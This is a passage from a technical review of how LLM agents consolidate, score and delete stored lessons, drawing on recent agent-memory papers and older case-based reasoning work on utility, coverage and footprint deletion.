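The model can group the wrong experiences together. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, GPT-5.4 often merged puzzles from different families into one entry. In one run, ten passes over 19 puzzles from all six families left a single entry in memory. Its instructions were to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing one color, the model followed these instructions and got all ten test grids wrong, whereas it got all ten right without memory.

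Merging can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same error in lessons from single attempts. GPT-5-mini wrote a memory for the task "recolor the largest object" and then rewrote it 50 times. The first version mentioned maximum size, but in the last version, the instruction was to find the "maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer specifies what to measure. In ScienceWorld, a memory the model merged across 15 tasks gained overgeneral entries about five times as fast as memories it built for one task at a time.

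The third problem arises when recent experience is too narrow. When the model consolidated puzzles from only one family, its memory fit those particular puzzles, and its success rate held up on exact repeats but collapsed on small variations. An agent that spends a month on one project could similarly write that project's habits into its general advice about testing.

### Letting the agent choose, and forbidding it to rewrite

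If forced merging causes the damage, an agent might do better when it can choose not to merge. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two stores, one for raw puzzles with their solutions and one for merged rules. At each step it could keep a raw example, delete an entry, or merge. It filled the first store quickly and put little in the second. When they removed the option to merge, it did about as well or better.

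The averages over ten runs don't support the abstract's claim that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. After 400 steps, the agents with a choice scored higher when updates came after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower with eight puzzles per update (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

The evidence for keeping the raw examples is much stronger. An agent that kept every solved puzzle averaged 76.6%, against 38.6% for one with no memory. To find out where consolidation lowers the score, the experimenters restricted what an update could do.

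| What each update may do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw examples, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

The three middle figures appear to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, so small gaps between them mean little. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old entries no longer helped. But at both batch sizes, the agent did better when it could delete entries than when it could only add them. This suggests that a retention policy can delete lessons freely as long as it doesn't reword the ones it keeps. A model loses some information when it first summarizes an example, and later rewriting adds to the loss.

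### Why agents merge anyway

Transcripts pile up without limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent needs some abstraction to combine what it learned in different places. Near-copies also crowd other lessons out of the prompt.

Merging methods differ a good deal in how much they overwrite. Dynamic Cheatsheet, in the version most of these experiments use, keeps one document of strategies and code snippets, which the model rewrites as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang) reports a case where this failed on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping that an agent operates by writing code. At one step the document held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no document.

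ACE keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the model. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes new entries. Ordinary code then adds these entries without rewriting the whole playbook. On AppWorld, a playbook built from training tasks raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score rose to 57.2% when the model had to learn from whether its code ran instead of from correct answers.

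ACE depends on feedback of that kind. On a task of labeling terms in financial reports, where nothing shows whether a label is right, ACE scored 67.3% when it learned during the task without the correct answers. The model without ACE scored 70.7%.

Separate entries didn't prevent the decline either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran ACE for 400 steps on AppWorld, and it finished 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. They also compared methods that merge past attempts with a plain list of those attempts. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 51.6% with no memory, 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, 75.3% with ACE, and 91.1% with the plain list. On AppWorld, ACE beat the plain list with some models. In both environments, the list contained a summary of each attempt instead of the raw log, so it was closer to written lessons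 than to transcripts. The ALFWorld result therefore counts against merging across attempts, but not against writing a lesson from each.

A more cautious kind of merging keeps most of the detail. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that merges two lessons only if following one amounts to following the other. The system collected 290 lessons from DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts at AppWorld tasks and merged them into 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson. An earlier version had asked the model for a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve, which read well. Those twelve raised task completion from 79.8% to 82.7%, while the 191 guidelines raised it to 89.3%. The difference is eleven tasks out of 168, which is more than the run-to-run noise. Most of the value was in advice that had come up only once, which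 a summarizer tends to drop.

Some models do better with less detail. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its own guidelines, but reached 55.4% when the system selected about 29 for each task. The selection depended on a record of which task each guideline came from and how many lessons supported it. Jayaram and colleagues found that an early version of their merging step had silently deleted this information.

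A rule can also be wrong even when many lessons support it. One of the system's best-supported guidelines told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page. Someone had to change the rule by hand to tell the agent to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

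### Summaries with the originals underneath

An agent can keep short summaries in its prompt without discarding the original messages. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hippocam that works this way. It divides its work into nested goals. When it finishes one, a model replaces the detailed messages with a summary of the results and lessons. As the history grows, another step merges older summaries into more abstract ones. The original messages stay in a tree below the summaries. When the agent needs a detail, it calls a recall tool that opens one level of the tree, and it can go deeper if needed. Knowledge that the agent reuses enters the next round of summaries along with the new results, while unused knowledge gradually loses detail.

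Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other memory systems on eight measures, all with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hippocam came first or tied for first on seven. After learning household tasks in ALFWorld, it made 78.9% progress on the science tasks in ScienceWorld, compared with 62.7% for ACE and 48.8% for the model with no memory. ACE did better when learning within ScienceWorld, reaching 91.9% to Hippocam's 81.9%. Some of Hippocam's seven wins are weak evidence that it is better. One was by 0.4 points, and on the tests of remembering conversations ACE and ReasoningBank did very badly, which is unsurprising because they store advice, not facts.

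Removing one part at a time gives a better idea of what merging contributes. Without the recall tool, accuracy on a long test of changing facts fell from 41.0% to 27.0%, so the summaries alone had lost information the agent needed. Without the merging of older summaries, accuracy at choosing the right software tool fell from 78.7% to 65.7%. In ALFWorld, the same change left success near 100%, but the text in view at the start of a task grew from 19,700 to 50,700 tokens. When Zeng and colleagues replaced this merging with an ACE-style playbook in ALFWorld, success was again near 100% and the agent took slightly more steps.

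Wang and colleagues go further and store no lessons. Their agent keeps transcripts and outcomes. When a new task arrives, it retrieves similar transcripts and either reads them directly or has a model write guidance for that task, which it discards afterwards. A simple learning rule picks between these options according to what worked on similar tasks. Of the four memory designs they compared, this one had the highest success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and environment, and it used the fewest model calls on average. Transcripts still pile up, and the agent can still repeat an old mistake from one of them. But in the time-zone example, the agent would write its advice only when the next date test failed, so it could use the new error message.

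## The utility of a stored lesson

Suppose the agent finds the missing condition and stores a narrower lesson: if a date test fails and the result is off by whole hours, check the machine's time zone. This lesson is short and correct, but it may not be worth keeping. A lesson's utility is the expected benefit of keeping it, minus the resources used to store, search for and read it.

### When more knowledge makes a system worse

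In the 1980s, researchers found that programs could get worse as they learned more. *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (Markovitch and Scott, 1988) reports experiments with a program that learned shortcuts through a space of possible states. Most of the shortcuts had negative value, even though they were correct and came from similar problems.

The utility problem arises when the effort of searching for relevant knowledge outweighs the benefit of applying it. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) describes the form this takes in case-based systems, called the swamping problem. Each new case makes every later search a little slower, and eventually the system spends more time searching than its cases save.

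Minton proposed a formula for deciding what to delete. He developed it for PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules to guide its own search:

utility = (application frequency × average saving) − match cost

The application frequency is the share of problems on which the rule applies, and the average saving is the average time it saves on those problems. The match cost is the time the program takes on every problem to check whether the rule applies. PRODIGY kept running totals of these quantities and discarded any rule with negative utility.

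The same calculation can be done in tokens. Suppose an agent uses a lesson in 2% of its tasks and saves 3,000 tokens each time, but keeping the lesson available adds 40 tokens to every task. The lesson then saves a net 0.02 × 3,000 − 40 = 20 tokens per task. If use falls to 1%, the result is 0.01 × 3,000 − 40 = −10, and the agent would be better off without the lesson. The break-even point is about 1.3%. Smyth and Keane point out that the use of any one item tends to fall as the store grows, so a lesson can start to use more tokens than it saves even if its text stays the same.

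The match cost depends on how the agent reads its lessons. If a playbook goes into every prompt, the agent has to process every lesson on every task. If the agent uses similarity search instead, a lesson it doesn't retrieve adds almost no computation.

Minton's formula measures only efficiency, whereas an agent's lessons also affect whether it succeeds. Markovitch and Scott (1993), in *Information Filtering*, give a more general definition. For a piece of knowledge *k* and a store *K*,

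utility(*k*) = E[performance with *K* and *k*] − E[performance with *K* alone],

where E is the average over the problems the system will face, and performance can mean success, cost or a mixture. They call *k* harmful if this is negative. The value depends on the problems, on the program that uses the knowledge, and on what else is in the store.

By this definition, a false lesson can be worth keeping. For example, the lesson "If a date test fails, set the time zone to UTC" is useful if most failing date tests in a project have the wrong time zone and the change is easy to try. A true lesson can be harmful if it rarely applies or repeats what the agent already knows. Markovitch and Scott knew of no harmful knowledge that was correct, often relevant and not redundant.

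### Why random deletion can work

Markovitch and Scott's program FUNES learned macros, which are sequences of steps that it could reuse as one. It became much faster when it kept the macros that saved the most search and were used most, but it did equally well when it discarded macros at random. FUNES had learned so many that there were several routes between most points, so deleting any group left other routes open and gave the program fewer options to search. FUNES could also solve problems without macros, whereas a case-based system that loses its only case for a problem can no longer solve it.

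Leaving records out of memory also has little effect on some recent agents. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system that uses past records to improve its plans. It relied on its 32-billion-parameter model for 35% of tasks without memory and about 17% with it. Adding records beyond a random sample of 25 made little difference. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), suppressing poor and duplicate records didn't meaningfully change accuracy, perhaps because the store held only hundreds of episodes.

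Random deletion is much riskier when good lessons are scarce. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines a store in which the agents themselves had graded 144 memories as trustworthy, though only 15 were correct. When 123 of them were demoted at random, about 13 of the correct ones were among them. A method designed to identify wrong memories demoted the same number without demoting any correct ones.

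### Choosing when to use a lesson

Markovitch and Scott list five points at which a learning system can be selective: which experiences it learns from, which parts of them it attends to, what it adds to the store, what it keeps there, and what it uses on a given problem. They compared the last three in LASSY, which speeds up programs in the logic language Prolog by storing results it has already proved. They trained it on 25 queries about a computer network and measured the work it needed for 20 others. Using all 117 stored results doubled the work, even though every one was correct.

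Adding only results whose proofs took a lot of computation didn't help until the threshold was so high that only 19 results remained, and those brought little benefit. Deleting the results with the lowest estimated utility didn't help until almost all were gone.

The stored results helped LASSY with queries that had an answer but were very harmful for queries that had none, because it repeated the same searches. Markovitch and Scott therefore had LASSY estimate from similar past queries how likely a new one was to succeed, and ignore its stored results if the probability was below one half. With this filter, it performed 2.5 times better than with no stored results.

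The original time-zone lesson has a similarly mixed record. Its average utility might be near zero, so a policy that deletes lessons by average utility could discard it, even though the agent only needed to ignore it in cases where it doesn't apply.

### Agents imitate the records they retrieve

A bad record can do more than waste time, because a language-model agent may imitate it. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled the task in a retrieved record, the outputs of their hospital, driving and network agents tended to resemble the recorded output. They call this the experience-following property. For the hospital agent, which writes code, they measured output similarity with a plagiarism detector. They found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 in the driving agent.

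Part of this correlation is expected, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A further test on the driving agent gives better evidence that records influence the output. Xiong and colleagues let the agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the recorded paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better than it had with the original paths, and the gap widened over time when it had been storing every record or those a language model approved. This is error propagation, in which the agent copies a flawed record, stores the flawed result, and later copies that too.

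When only attempts that passed the strict check against the right answer entered the store, the gap shrank. By the end of the run, after about 2,000 tasks, the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this result. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an agent may find some outputs easier to reuse than others.

The strict check also kept the store smaller. On hospital records, the agent added 912 entries under the strict check and 2,311 when it stored everything.

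### Deleting by use and by results

Xiong and colleagues then tested two rules for deleting records.

- Deletion by use. Every 200 or 300 tasks, the agent deletes each record that it has hardly retrieved since the last check. The limit was zero retrievals for hospital records and one for the other two agents.
- Deletion by results. Once the agent has retrieved a record about five times, it averages the evaluator's scores on the tasks where it did so. It deletes the record if that average is too low.

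In symbols, let *f* be the number of times the agent has retrieved a record and Φ(*m*) the evaluator's score on the *m*-th of those tasks. Deletion by results removes the record when

(1/*f*) · Σ Φ(*m*) ≤ β, summed over *m* = 1 to *f*.

With the strict check, the threshold β was 0.7 for hospital records and 0.5 for network attacks. The driving agent used a limit on the average error in the predicted path.

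A combined policy removes records that are rarely used as well as records with poor results. (The paper's formula multiplies the two tests, which would delete only records that fail both, but the combined policy left fewer records than either rule alone.)

The same evaluator selected what to add and supplied the scores used for deletion. The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

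| Evaluator and deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Model, by use | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Model, by results | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Model, combined | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Strict check, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
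| Strict check, by use | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict check, by results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict check, combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deletion by use removed 60% to 85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. Most of the records were evidently unnecessary, much like the macros in FUNES.

The effect of deleting lessons based on their results depended on the evaluator. With the strict check, deletion raised success in all three settings. With the model as evaluator, it lowered success by 3.0 points on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, and raised it by only 0.7 on hospital records. The combined policy with the model did worse than no deletion in every setting. Differences of a point or two could be chance, but a drop of 7.6 points over 1,200 tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

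For network attacks, when the model was the evaluator, deleting records by their results left more records than deleting none. The model must therefore have approved more attempts, although fewer were correct. The deletion rule may have failed because it favored records that led to answers the model approved, whether or not they were right.

Xiong and colleagues explain the gains under the strict check by what they call misaligned experience replay. Some records look similar to new tasks but provide little guidance, because the agent's output does not resemble the output in the record. The deleted records were disproportionately of this kind.

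In a harder test, the hospital and driving tasks were grouped by type and presented one group at a time. Performance generally stayed close to that in the original order. On hospital records, deletion by results did worse than the combined policy in this test, so deleting unused records may help when the work changes. In another harder test, an agent limited to 100 hospital records still did better than one with 100 fixed records. Later systems have kept the basic rule. *RefCon* (2026), for example, also deletes a memory if its average utility is too low after a minimum number of retrievals.

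### Does a poor record justify deletion?

Deleting a lesson because of its past results makes sense only if three things are true.

- The evaluator judges the attempts accurately.
- The outcomes show what each lesson contributed.
- Lessons that helped in the past will help in the future.

Whether deletion helps can depend on the evaluator's accuracy. On network attacks, deleting lessons based on their results gained 4.3 points when the evaluator was the strict check, but lost 7.6 points when it was the model.

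A memory's success rate can misrepresent its contribution. The simple score that *When to Forget* (2026) calls Memory Worth is the success rate of the attempts in which the agent retrieved a memory, weighted by how much the memory influenced each attempt. Suppose one lesson raises success on hard tasks from 10% to 40%, while another has no effect but is retrieved on easy tasks that the agent solves 90% of the time. The useful lesson scores 0.4 and the useless one 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes the useful lesson. Minton's formula avoids this mistake because it counts how much a rule saves compared with not having it.

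Agents also tend to read several lessons at once. The standard update, as *RoMeRL* (2026) describes it, gives each of them the same reward. *Memory as Belief* (2026) tries to separate their effects by comparing the full set's result with the results when one memory at a time is missing. But if two lessons contain the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear worthless and a policy might delete both. *MemCredit* (2026) therefore measures the effect of adding a memory to various smaller sets:

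credit(*m* given *S*) = E[outcome with *S* and *m*] − E[outcome with *S*]

If *S* lacks the duplicate, the lesson gets credit. This is better in principle, but the agent has to attempt tasks under several conditions to determine the credit.

A lesson that the agent never retrieves is harder still to judge. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, split a memory's utility on a question *q* into two factors:

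utility(*m*, *q*) = P(the agent retrieves *m* for *q*) × (effect of *m* when retrieved)

If the probability of retrieving a memory is zero, its utility is zero, however valuable it might have been. On two tests of remembering long conversations, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories needed for the answers. It also occurred in Mem0, where needed memories that the system didn't retrieve had a median rank of 139 out of 291. Evicting memories by estimated utility did no better than chance.

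Their remedy is to reserve a few places in the prompt for memories chosen at random. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 memories, each memory gets five or six trials. The estimated utility then ranked a needed memory above an unneeded one 66% of the time, up from 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The memories were facts from conversations, and results may differ for lessons about fixing software, but similarity search can miss either kind.

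Even retrieved lessons may get too few trials. An agent that retrieves a lesson in 2% of tasks needs 250 tasks, on average, to retrieve it five times. If the agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks where it retrieves the lesson, it still has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding on at most two of those five. With a threshold of 0.5, it would then delete the lesson because of bad luck.

The evidence is mixed on whether a memory's past usefulness predicts its future usefulness. Behnam and Wang could identify needed memories fairly well, with a score of 0.78, when they estimated utility on the same question they were testing. None of the averages they tried over past questions predicted a memory's value on new ones. This makes sense for conversations, because a question about a friend's birthday does little to predict whether someone will later ask about the friend's job. An agent that fixes bugs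 in one project all year does more repetitive work, so its past results may be a better guide.

### Ranking lessons by a learned score

Several systems from 2026 learn a utility score for each memory. The best evidence for this approach comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL* (a third lead author named Zhang). Each memory holds a vector for the original task, a model's summary of the attempt, and a score *Q*. After each new attempt, the system updates the scores of the memories the agent read:

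*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + α · (*r* − *Q*(old))

Here *r* is the reward and α controls the speed of learning. With α = 0.1, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success with reward 1, then falls to 0.495 after a failure with reward 0. For each new task, MemRL first finds memories of similar tasks and then ranks them by

(1 − λ) · similarity + λ · *Q*,

after putting both quantities on a common scale. In the notation that Zhou and colleagues introduced with Memento, it learns the retrieval rule μ.

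Zhang and colleagues let agents learn over repeated passes through a set of tasks, then froze the agents' memory stores and tested them on new tasks. The tasks were BigCodeBench coding problems, operating-system and database tasks, and ALFWorld. MemP is a system that stores procedures from past attempts and retrieves them without a learned score.

| Memory | Coding | Operating system | Database | ALFWorld |
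|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Similarity search | 47.9% | 71.3% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| MemP | 49.4% | 72.0% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| MemRL | 50.8% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% |

MemRL came first on all four, beating the best alternative tested by 0.7 to 2.9 points. (On database tasks, that alternative was Mem0, with 93.5%.) The gains are small but consistent, and simpler methods also achieved most of the improvement over having no memory.

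MemRL averaged 77.2% on its tenth pass through the tasks it learned from, which included difficult exam questions from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 73.6% for MemP and 63.1% with no memory. It solved 79.8% of tasks at least once in ten passes, but much of that figure comes from retrying, since an agent with no memory solved 74.3% in ten tries.

The agent succeeded 21.5% of the time with the lowest-scoring memories and 88.1% with the highest-scoring ones, and the correlation between score and success was 0.861. *MemQ* (2026), a later system of the same kind, found a correlation of 0.640 over 480 attempts. These correlations are weak evidence that the memories caused the success, because memories from easy tasks get high scores and are retrieved again on easy tasks. A better test is to vary λ, which sets the balance between similarity and score. MemRL did best when the two counted equally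 and worse with either alone, so the score added useful information beyond similarity. About 12% of the highest-scoring memories came from failed attempts, which an agent that stored only successes would have discarded.

MemRL uses its scores to rank memories and doesn't delete any. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives more direct evidence on what to keep. When storage was limited, keeping the corrections with the largest verified improvements and the most helpful reuse scored 5.5 points higher than choosing corrections by similarity.

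Ranking lets the system correct an unfair score later, but only if the agent reads the memory again, which a low rank makes unlikely. Reserving a place in the prompt for a randomly chosen memory, as Behnam and Wang do, would give low-ranked memories another chance. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their update doesn't identify which of several memories deserves the credit.

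## Coverage and redundancy

A lesson that is correct and useful by itself can still add nothing to a store that already covers the same problems. If an agent already keeps the advice to run tests with a fixed clock, time zone and language, the narrower lesson about results that are off by whole hours may never change an outcome. Scoring each lesson separately doesn't reveal this overlap, because both lessons may have good records. The policy has to compare which problems each lesson solves.

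Smyth and Keane noticed that a policy that keeps whatever saves the most time, such as Minton's, can delete the only case that solves some class of problems. They worked out how case-based systems can delete cases while protecting competence, the range of problems a system can solve with its current store.

### Which case solves which problem

The coverage of a case is the set of problems the system can solve by retrieving that case and adapting its solution. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases the system can use to solve it.

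Nobody can list every future problem, so Smyth and Keane treat the stored cases as a sample. Each case contains an old problem, and the system can check which other cases would have solved it. For a store *C*,

Coverage(*c*) = all *c*′ in *C* such that the system can adapt *c* to solve the problem in *c*′,

Reachable(*c*) = all *c*′ in *C* such that the system can adapt *c*′ to solve the problem in *c*.

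The table shows a store of six cases. In an agent's memory, *a* could be the advice to fix the clock, time zone and language, *b* a lesson about time zones, and *c* a lesson about language settings. Lessons *d* and *e* could be notes about database timeouts, and *f* a note about a leap-year bug.

| Case | Problems it solves | Cases that solve its problem | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | Pivotal |
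| *b* | *b* | *a*, *b* | Auxiliary |
| *c* | *c* | *a*, *c* | Auxiliary |
| *d* | *d*, *e* | *d*, *e* | Support |
| *e* | *d*, *e* | *d*, *e* | Support |
| *f* | *f* | *f* | Pivotal |

Smyth and Keane distinguish four kinds of case.

- Pivotal. No other case solves its problem, so deleting it always reduces competence. Pivotal cases tend to be outliers.
- Auxiliary. Some other case solves everything this one solves, and more. Deleting it can make the system slower but not less competent.
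- Support. It belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage. The system can lose all but one of the group without losing a problem.
- Spanning. It links areas that other cases cover independently. Suppose *g* solves its own problem and *h*'s, *h* solves its own and *i*'s, and *i* solves only its own. While *g* and *i* are in the store, *h* adds nothing, but if the system deletes *i*, then *h* is the only case that solves *i*'s problem.

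(The paper's formula for a spanning case is looser than its description in words. Every case that isn't pivotal satisfies it.)

Deleting *b*, *c* and *d* from the six-case store doesn't reduce its competence, because *a*, *e* and *f* still solve all six problems. Smyth and Keane call the smallest store with full competence the competence footprint. A policy that deletes the least-used cases might delete *f* first, since leap-year bugs are rare, and the store could then no longer solve one of the six problems.

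### Footprint deletion

When the store is full, footprint deletion chooses a case to remove in a fixed order.

1. If there are auxiliary cases, delete one of them.
2. Otherwise, delete a case from the largest support group.
3. If there are no support groups, delete a spanning case.
4. Delete a pivotal case only if nothing else is left.

To choose between cases of the same kind, the policy can delete the one whose problem the most other cases can solve, or the one with the least coverage. In the example, it deletes *b* and *c*, then one of the two timeout notes, say *d*. Now *e* is the only case left in its group, and the system relabels it as pivotal if the group grew out of a pivotal case. If the store can hold only two cases, the least-coverage rule deletes *f*, because that leaves one problem unsolved, while deleting *e* would leave two.

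Recomputing all the sets after every change would take a lot of computation, so Smyth and Keane update the labels by rules of thumb. For example, when the system solves a new problem by adapting a pivotal case, the old and new cases become a support group. This assumes both cases have the same coverage, which may not be true.

Footprint deletion alone can discard a case that saves a lot of time and keep an equivalent one that saves little. Smyth and Keane therefore combine it with Minton's utility metric. The system uses the competence order to pick candidates for deletion, then deletes the one with the lowest utility.

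One experiment tested four policies on a program that estimates house values from similar houses. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. It then worked through those problems, storing new cases up to a limit of 75. After that, it had to delete a case before it could add another.

| Policy | Competence at the end |
|---|---|
| Footprint deletion | 100% |
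| Footprint deletion combined with utility | 100% |
| Random deletion | 86% |
| Utility deletion | 80% |

Competence began to fall under random and utility deletion almost as soon as the store was full, after 25 problems. Utility deletion may have done worse than random deletion because it deletes rarely used cases, which are often the outliers. But each policy had only one run, and the gap between the two is about ten problems.

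A second experiment varied the limit from 5 to 95 cases. The original store had 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases, and 25 support cases in 7 groups. The program therefore needed only 27 of its 50 cases, which were the pivotal cases and one from each support group. With a limit just above 25, the footprint policies reached about 90% of full competence, and the other two policies reached about 60%.

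### Adding cases one at a time

Zhu and Yang (1999), in *Remembering to Add*, proposed a policy that works in the opposite direction. It starts with an empty store and repeatedly adds the case that solves the most problems not yet covered. In the six-case example, it adds *a* (three new problems), then *d* or *e* (two), then *f* (one).

This is a greedy algorithm. It makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead, so it can miss the best store. Suppose there is room for two cases, and the three candidates solve problems 2 to 5, 1 to 3, and 4 to 6. The greedy policy takes the first candidate because it solves four problems, and adding either of the others brings the total to five. The second and third candidates together would have solved all six.

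Finding the best store of a given size is an NP-complete problem, so an exact search is generally impractical for large stores. Yang and Zhu (2001), in *A Case-Addition Policy for Case-Base Maintenance*, prove that the greedy store always has at least 63% of the coverage of the best store of the same size. A short version of the argument compares the greedy store with a best store of *k* cases. Those *k* cases together solve everything the greedy store still lacks by comparison, so at least one of them would close 1/*k* or more of the gap. The greedy policy picks a case that adds at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/*k*) of the gap, and after *k* steps

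greedy coverage ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*] × best coverage.

The factor in square brackets is 75% for two cases, and it falls toward 63% as *k* grows.

Yang and Zhu tested the greedy policy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. Four disks have 81 possible positions, so there are 6,561 problems of getting from one position to another. A case covered a problem if the solution needed at most two steps that weren't in the case. A random choice of 200 cases covered 86% of the problems, while the greedy policy covered all of them with 58. Its first 5 cases covered half the problems, its first 20 covered 90%, and the last 38 added only 10%. The greedy policy also beat footprint deletion on this puzzle. Yang and Zhu's guarantee concerns the worst case, and they don't claim that adding is better than deleting on average.

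Their definition of coverage also allows for some problems being more common than others. If *F*(*x*) is how often problem *x* occurs,

coverage = (sum of *F*(*x*) over the problems solved) / (sum of *F*(*x*) over all problems).

They set *F* to a constant in their analysis, but note that a designer can use any measure of usefulness. For an agent, *F* could include the harm a failure causes, so that a rare bug in a payment system would count for more than a common formatting error.

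### Relative coverage

Smyth and McKenna later developed a finer measure. As Jalali and Leake (2014), in *Adaptation-Guided Case Base Maintenance*, describe it, relative coverage favors cases that solve problems few other cases can solve. Each problem is worth one point, which the cases that solve it share equally:

relative coverage(*c*) = Σ 1 / |Reachable(*c*′)|, summed over all *c*′ in Coverage(*c*).

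In the six-case store, *a* scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The timeout notes *d* and *e* score 1 each, as does *f*, and *b* and *c* score ½ each. The system then goes through the cases from highest to lowest score and keeps a case only if the ones already kept can't solve its problem. It keeps *a*, one timeout note and *f*, forming a footprint without labeling any cases.

This calculation becomes slow as the store grows, because the system compares every case with every other. Zhang, Zhang and Leake (2016), in *Case-Base Maintenance*, ran it on a stream of holiday bookings. It took about 6 minutes for 100 bookings and almost 10 hours for 1,000, which is 95 times as long. They hadn't optimized the code, but the increase is close to the factor of 100 expected from quadratic growth.

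The alternative method processes each case once, as it arrives, and keeps the case if adding it improves the store by more than a set amount. This took about five hours for 1,000 bookings. The resulting store had higher competence than the one built with relative coverage, but competence was measured with the same function that the new method was designed to maximize. Relative coverage still found closer matches for incoming bookings.

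### Two stores with the same competence

Coverage measures which problems a system can solve, regardless of how quickly it solves them. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, argue that a small, competent store is only a means to good performance. A designer who pursues it for its own sake may get a system that solves every problem but needs more work to solve each one.

In one example, every problem is a point on a line, and adapting a case takes more work the farther it is from the problem. Two stores each contain two cases and solve the same problems. One store has a case closer to where most of the problems are, so the system does less work on average. A greedy policy that considers only coverage picks the store that requires more work.

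Leake and Wilson propose a measure called relative performance. For each problem a case solves, it compares the cost of adapting that case with the cost of adapting the worst alternative:

relative performance(*c*) = Σ [1 − cost(*c*, *c*′) / worst cost(*c*′)], summed over all *c*′ in Coverage(*c*).

If a case needs two steps of adaptation and the worst alternative needs eight, the case earns 0.75 for that problem.

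They compared the measures on a route planner for a simulated network of three cities. The planner began with 1,000 stored routes. A route covered a problem if the planner could adapt it to that problem in at most five steps. All three methods kept a route only if the routes already kept didn't cover it, but each method considered the routes in a different order.

| Order in which the planner considers routes | Routes kept | Average cost of adaptation |
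|---|---|---|
| No special order | 262 | 2.96 |
| By relative coverage | 204 | 3.19 |
| By relative performance | 284 | 2.87 |

Relative coverage gave the smallest store and the most work per problem. Relative performance reduced the work by 10%, but it kept 80 more routes, and the extra routes alone might explain the improvement.

A further experiment kept the stores the same size and sent 95% of requests to one or two of the three cities. Relative performance required less work than relative coverage in all but one test. But Leake and Wilson weighted only relative performance by how often each kind of request occurred, which gave it an advantage. The result is good evidence that a policy should consider how common each kind of problem is, though weaker evidence for measuring how much work adaptation takes, since Yang and Zhu's formula can also weight coverage by frequency.

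The same objection applies when each step an agent takes uses time and compute. Two lessons may both lead to a correct repair, one after five commands and the other after forty, and coverage alone does not favor the shorter route.

### Cases that help other cases

A case can also contribute to competence indirectly. Jalali and Leake studied programs that predict a number, such as the price of a car, and work out their own adaptation rules by comparing stored cases. If two stored cars differ in engine power and price, the program can use that difference to adjust the price of a third car. Deleting a case therefore removes both a possible answer and some of the rules for adjusting other answers.

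Their method, adaptation-guided maintenance, scores a case on both roles:

score = α × (value as a source of answers) + (1 − α) × (value for making rules).

They tuned α on training data from four domains: car prices, fuel consumption, house values and computer performance. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, so the rules got 80% to 95% of the weight. In the smallest stores, adaptation-guided maintenance had prediction errors at least 32% lower than random deletion. It did best everywhere except at three store sizes on car prices, where relative coverage did slightly better. Some coverage methods did worse than random deletion at the smallest sizes.

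The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the new method also made predictions in a more sophisticated way. But it usually beat a version that made predictions the same way and chose its cases at random, so the choice of cases did matter.

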